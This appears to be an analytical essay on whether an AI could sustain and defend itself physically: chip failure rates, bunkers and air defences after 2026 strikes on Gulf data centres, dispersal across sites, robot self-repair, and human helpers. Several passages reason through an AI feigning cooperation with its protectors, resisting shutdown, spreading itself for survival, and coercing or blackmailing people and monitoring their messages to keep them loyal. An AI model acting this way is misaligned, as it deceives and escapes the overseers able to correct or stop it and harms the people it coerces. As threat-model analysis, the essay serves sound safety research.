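Few data centre operators had considered air strikes by states before March 2026, according to James Shires of the British think tank Virtual Routes in Technology Magazine's *How War Puts Middle East Digital Infrastructure at Risk*.

### How long the machines would last without repairs

The usual estimate of how fast AI chips fail comes from Meta's training of Llama 3 on about 16,384 of them. Over 54 days, Meta traced 148 unexpected interruptions to faulty processors and 72 to their memory. Those 220 faults amount to 1.3% of the chips in 54 days, or about 9% a year, and TrendForce reports the same annual figure. At that rate, if nobody replaced the failed chips, 62% would still work after five years and 39% after ten.

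That probably overstates the permanent losses, because Meta counted interruptions to a job, and a chip that interrupts a job may work again after a restart. Staff had to intervene significantly only three times in the 54 days, because automated systems handled the other interruptions.

Newer figures from Meta are mixed. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day in a job that used about 32,000 chips, and they attribute 30% of the interruptions to memory or processor faults. With eight chips in each server, those faults amount to about 3% of the chips a year. They also report a failure every 18 minutes when Meta used 100,000 chips. If memory and processor faults made up the same share of those failures, the annual rate would again be about 9%.

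| Years without repair | Chips still working, losing 3% a year | Chips still working, losing 9% a year | Chance that power and cooling still work, at 30% risk a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 91% | 70% |
| 5 | 86% | 62% | 17% |
| 10 | 74% | 39% | 3% |

The last column uses an invented 30% chance each year of a power or cooling failure that nobody fixes. The true risk could be much higher, especially if the people who run the grid also stopped working. The site would then probably last only until its own fuel ran out.

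The AI would be unlikely to run out of working chips before something else stopped it. The hypothetical model with 12 trillion weights, at two bytes each, needs at least 84 of the largest chips. A site that started with 10,000 and lost 9% a year would still have about 90 after 50 years. That figure is only a rough guide, since old chips presumably fail faster than new ones. Software can move work from a dead chip to a working one, but a single fault in the power supply or the cooling can stop every chip in the building.

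There isn't much evidence on how chips age. TrendForce passes on a warning that they will probably fail more often after a year of heavy use. But Goedecke points out that Google claims to have eight-year-old AI chips in constant use. Goedecke also cites the head of AWS, who said in February 2026 that the company had never retired a server built on Nvidia's A100, which went on sale in 2020. Those machines had staff, clean air and steady cooling, so they show how long a chip can last with good care.

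An AI could provide part of that care itself. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,168 chips at the University of Illinois over 855 days. Some serious errors cleared only after someone reset the chip or restarted the machine. One such recovery took 23 hours, and one memory error lasted 17 days because nobody was monitoring for it. A system that monitored its own hardware could have dealt with both much sooner.

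ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, uses software to recover automatically from failures during AI training. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), the software detected 38,236 explicit failures in three months on 9,600 chips, about four per chip, yet the machines spent 97% of the time on useful training. Most of those failures clearly didn't destroy anything, so an unattended data centre might keep running through many failures until a part broke that someone had to replace.

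### Three routes compared

| Route | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Protection by owners and states | Shelters, air defences and trained staff | The protectors can switch the system off themselves |
| Dispersal in place of fortification | Slower training, and more sites to supply | Every site still needs power, parts and people |
| Machines that guard and repair themselves | Automating a large part of industry | The machines need chips, parts and repairs too |

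An AI could combine these, and a valuable one would probably get some of the protection without asking for it.

### Shelters and air defences since March 2026

The Iranian drone strikes on AWS made air attack a practical concern for data centre builders. The best-documented response is the UAE's move towards splitting up its planned AI campus. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* cites six people familiar with the matter, four of whom consider the split likely. Officials are also considering drone and missile interceptors, electronic jamming, blast-resistant concrete, and backup power and cooling. They may put some buildings underground and the most sensitive data inside mountains.

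Most of this is still only planned. The first phase, a one-gigawatt cluster costing $30 billion, is expected to go ahead with some modifications, but Reuters couldn't establish what the changes would cost or how long they would take. G42, the Emirati company in charge, says work is going as planned. Russia is considering similar measures because of Ukrainian drones. Cawley (2026) reports in *Russia wants to camouflage its data centers to stop them being bombed* that it might also move its data centers underground.

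Companies in the United States, China and Europe have already put data centres in old mines, caves and Cold War bunkers. *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* (Jones, 2026) gives prices from Larry Hall, who sells bunkers in Kansas and so has a commercial interest in the subject. Hall puts a new nuclear-hardened bunker in the United States at more than $2,000 per square foot, twice the cost of building above ground. A shelter for an average data centre might cost $200 million before power, cooling and servers. Reusing an old bunker can be far cheaper. One of 54,000 square feet was priced at $45 million, or about $830 per square foot.

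These sums are small compared with the price of the chips. If a $30 billion campus needed ten shelters at $200 million each, they would cost $2 billion. About half of that would be spent on above-ground buildings anyway, so the shelters would make the campus roughly 3% more expensive. The owners may care more about delay. Hall expects an underground site to take more than three years to build, compared with one and a half to three years for an ordinary one. An underground site is also harder to cool, maintain and enlarge.

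A shelter also protects only what is inside it, and power lines, substations and water supplies mostly stay on the surface. The March strikes did much of their damage by disrupting power. If a bunker lost electricity, the weights would stay safe on their disks, but no instance of the AI could run.

Air defence could cover the surface equipment too. Technology Magazine's *How Conflict Is Threatening the Gulf’s Cloud Infrastructure* describes a proposal to extend dome-style missile defences to major data centres. It gives no price but says the cost of equipment, upkeep and trained crews could change whether building in the Gulf makes financial sense. The region has a lot to protect, as Forbes' *Nakon vojnih ciljeva, oni su sljedeći na meti* reports one gigawatt of data centres in operation across the Middle East, 2.2 gigawatts under construction and 12 more in planning.

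Companies can't easily defend their data centres themselves. According to Forbes, American law doesn't let private operators destroy drones, and nearly all data centre insurance excludes war. AWS credited customers an estimated $150 million for the services they lost in March. Russia has only recently relaxed a similar ban, and the security consultant Alexey Lukatsky told Vesti in October 2026 that private firms there have no air defence specialists. An interviewee in EnterpriseAM said that protecting industry in wartime is a job for governments.

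Governments may physically defend an AI for reasons unrelated to whether it has a self-protective drive. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the United States deter conflict over AI partly by making its AI industry more resilient. If that worked, a rival would have less to gain from an attack, and an AI in that industry would be harder for outsiders to destroy.

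An AI that relied on a protector for physical defence would be no harder for that protector to destroy. A government that surrounds a data centre with interceptors, for example, also has soldiers at the gate and authority over the power supply. The AI would therefore have good reason to stay useful and avoid alarming anyone. It might look cooperative for as long as it depended on its protector, whatever it planned to do afterwards.

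### Dispersal in place of fortification

An AI's weights are easy to store in several places. Murat Kantarcioglu, a computer scientist at Virginia Tech, told Jones that keeping copies in different regions is the cheapest way to protect any data.

Machines are harder to spread out, because chips that work together on one training run have to exchange results constantly. Salpekar and colleagues found that messages between chips in different but nearby buildings take 30 times as long as messages within a rack. Clubic's *Guerre en Iran* makes the same point about the UAE's new plan, which will probably buy less useful performance for the same money and slow training.

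Meta has found a way to keep more of a training run going when chips fail. Its engineers divided a run into groups of several thousand chips, kept each group inside one building, and let the groups exchange results less often. When a chip fails, only its own group stops. With about 100,000 chips, this raised the share of time spent on useful training from 44% to 80%. The engineers designed the method for everyday breakdowns, but it would also help after an attack. A run divided equally among five buildings could lose one and continue at about four-fifths of its speed.

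A trained model is easier to spread across many sites than one still in training, because each instance needs fast connections only among its own chips. A hundred instances could run in 100 places and seldom communicate. For a system whose main goal was to keep running, many modest sites would probably be a better choice than one bunker.

But spreading an AI across more sites requires more people. A hundred sites need a hundred power connections and someone near each who can replace a fan, and any of those people could also turn the machines off. An attacker might still be able to reach all the sites. The UAE's new ones, for example, would be in one small country, within range of the same enemy.

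A site this large is hard to hide, so secrecy is a poor substitute for distance. Iran's armed forces published a video with a map purporting to show where the UAE campus was under construction. The location wasn't public then, and two people familiar with the matter confirmed it to Reuters. A small site would be easier to hide, but it could run fewer instances of the AI.

### Machines that guard and repair themselves

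Some data centres already use drones, self-driving vehicles and wheeled humanoid robots to patrol the grounds, according to Jones. These machines extend what the guards can see. To replace the staff, machines would also have to repair the facility, repair each other and obtain the parts.

How much replacement hardware an AI needs depends on how long it has to run. To keep 10,000 chips working for ten years at a 9% annual failure rate, a site would use about 9,000 spares, nearly doubling the original purchase. At 3%, it would use about 3,000. A system with a ten-year goal could conceivably rely on stored spares, provided something could install them. A system that had to run indefinitely would need a supply of new chips.

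Making chips is among the hardest industrial tasks, and few companies can do it. Hendrycks and colleagues describe Taiwan as central to the production of AI chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC is the bottleneck even for companies that design their own chips, such as Google, and its most advanced factories depend on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. The factories also need mines for very pure quartz, chemical plants, shipping and power. An AI that lost access to this supply chain could keep its existing machines running for a while but couldn't replace them.

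Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, defines self-sufficient AI as a population of AIs, with its chips, robots, mines and power stations, that could go on copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died (*Self-sufficient AI*, 2026). She wrote in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that such a population might exist within five years and is more likely than not to exist within ten, by early 2036.

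The journalist Timothy B. Lee's estimate differs by decades. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, his conversation with Cotra in the magazine *Asterisk*, he gives a median estimate of 50 years, with less than a 10% chance that it happens within 20 years and a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

Cotra and Lee disagree partly about why today's humanoid robots aren't very useful. Cotra thinks the robots mainly lack good enough minds, which AI progress could supply quickly. Lee thinks their bodies fall short too. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick up an egg without crushing it, and a human body can work for decades with food and rest.

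Cotra believes manufacturers make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year. If they made 10,000 this year and doubled output every year, the total built would pass 10 million in the tenth year, 100 million in the fourteenth and a billion in the seventeenth. Lee allows 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to 100 million or a billion robots, which is about the same pace. Cotra and Lee therefore differ less about how fast factories can expand than about when a robot worth building in such numbers will exist.

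Reliability could matter as much as quantity. Lee imagines a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week. If another robot needed a day to mend it, repairs would take up about an eighth of the fleet's working time. If mending it took a week, repairs would take up half, and if it took many weeks, the fleet could do little else, however many robots it had. People don't have this problem, which is one reason Lee expects factories to go on pairing specialised machines with a human who does the last 1% of the job.

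Lee also argues that chipmaking depends on knowledge nobody has written down. He thinks that if everyone in the industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity could take decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will already have trained AIs on that knowledge, because automating those jobs is profitable, and that more capable AIs will learn faster by trial and error. Her replies are convincing for the factories, where profits are enormous, but weaker for the thousands of supporting trades where nobody has much to gain from automating the last few tasks.

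Lee has the better evidence from recent history. Six years after he first wrote about sidewalk delivery robots that seemed to work well, they still weren't everywhere, and Waymo's driverless taxis are spreading slowly although the technology works. But neither industry had a superintelligence to help it. Cotra also thinks a superintelligence might skip the robots and design something smaller and closer to biology. Lee won't rule that out but suspects it would take decades. Both forecasts are largely intuitive and can't settle the matter, but Lee and Cotra agree that no AI could maintain itself today.

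### People in place of robots

An AI might not need robots to defend it if it could get people to do the work. The philosopher Toby Ord blames the media and Hollywood for the idea that an AI takeover requires an army of robots. He argues that the humans who did the most damage in history used words to win control over others, rather than relying on their own physical strength. An AI with internet access could do the same, and gather money and helpers by persuasion or blackmail. People would then run its power stations, repair its chips and guard its buildings.

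Lee accepts that an AI could in theory direct a whole society through people with cameras and earpieces at least a decade before robots could replace them, but he doesn't think people would put up with it. An AI that depends on people can lose their support, and those who maintain its power supply are best placed to cut it off.

The risk that a helper will defect grows with the number of helpers. Suppose 50 technicians and guards keep a site running against their government's orders, and each independently has a 2% chance of changing sides in any year. The chance that at least one does so in a year is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. With 500 helpers, it is nearly certain. The others might stop a single defector, but the AI would have to watch every helper constantly.

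Ord's comparison with human leaders also suggests why support can last. Dictators rely on soldiers, clerks and engineers who could all stop obeying at once, yet some have ruled for decades because anyone who disobeys alone takes a serious risk. An AI that could read its helpers' messages might make it even harder for them to act together.

Most of the people an AI depends on would not have to choose a side either. Grid engineers supply a data centre along with every hospital and household in the area, and they would keep doing so without being persuaded. A technician who thinks the instructions come from the company has no reason to refuse them. People can therefore withdraw support most easily in an open conflict, when everyone knows which machines the AI is using and can cut them off without cutting themselves off.

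Cotra guesses that the current population of AIs depends on the work of tens of millions of people. She thinks that AIs could take control of the world while still relying on people for important physical tasks, and that the danger depends heavily on how many people they need. Nobody could secretly coerce ten million workers, but once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, a few willing defectors or blackmailed employees could make the difference. She wants researchers to map the whole chain of production, count the essential people, and track how quickly that number shrinks.
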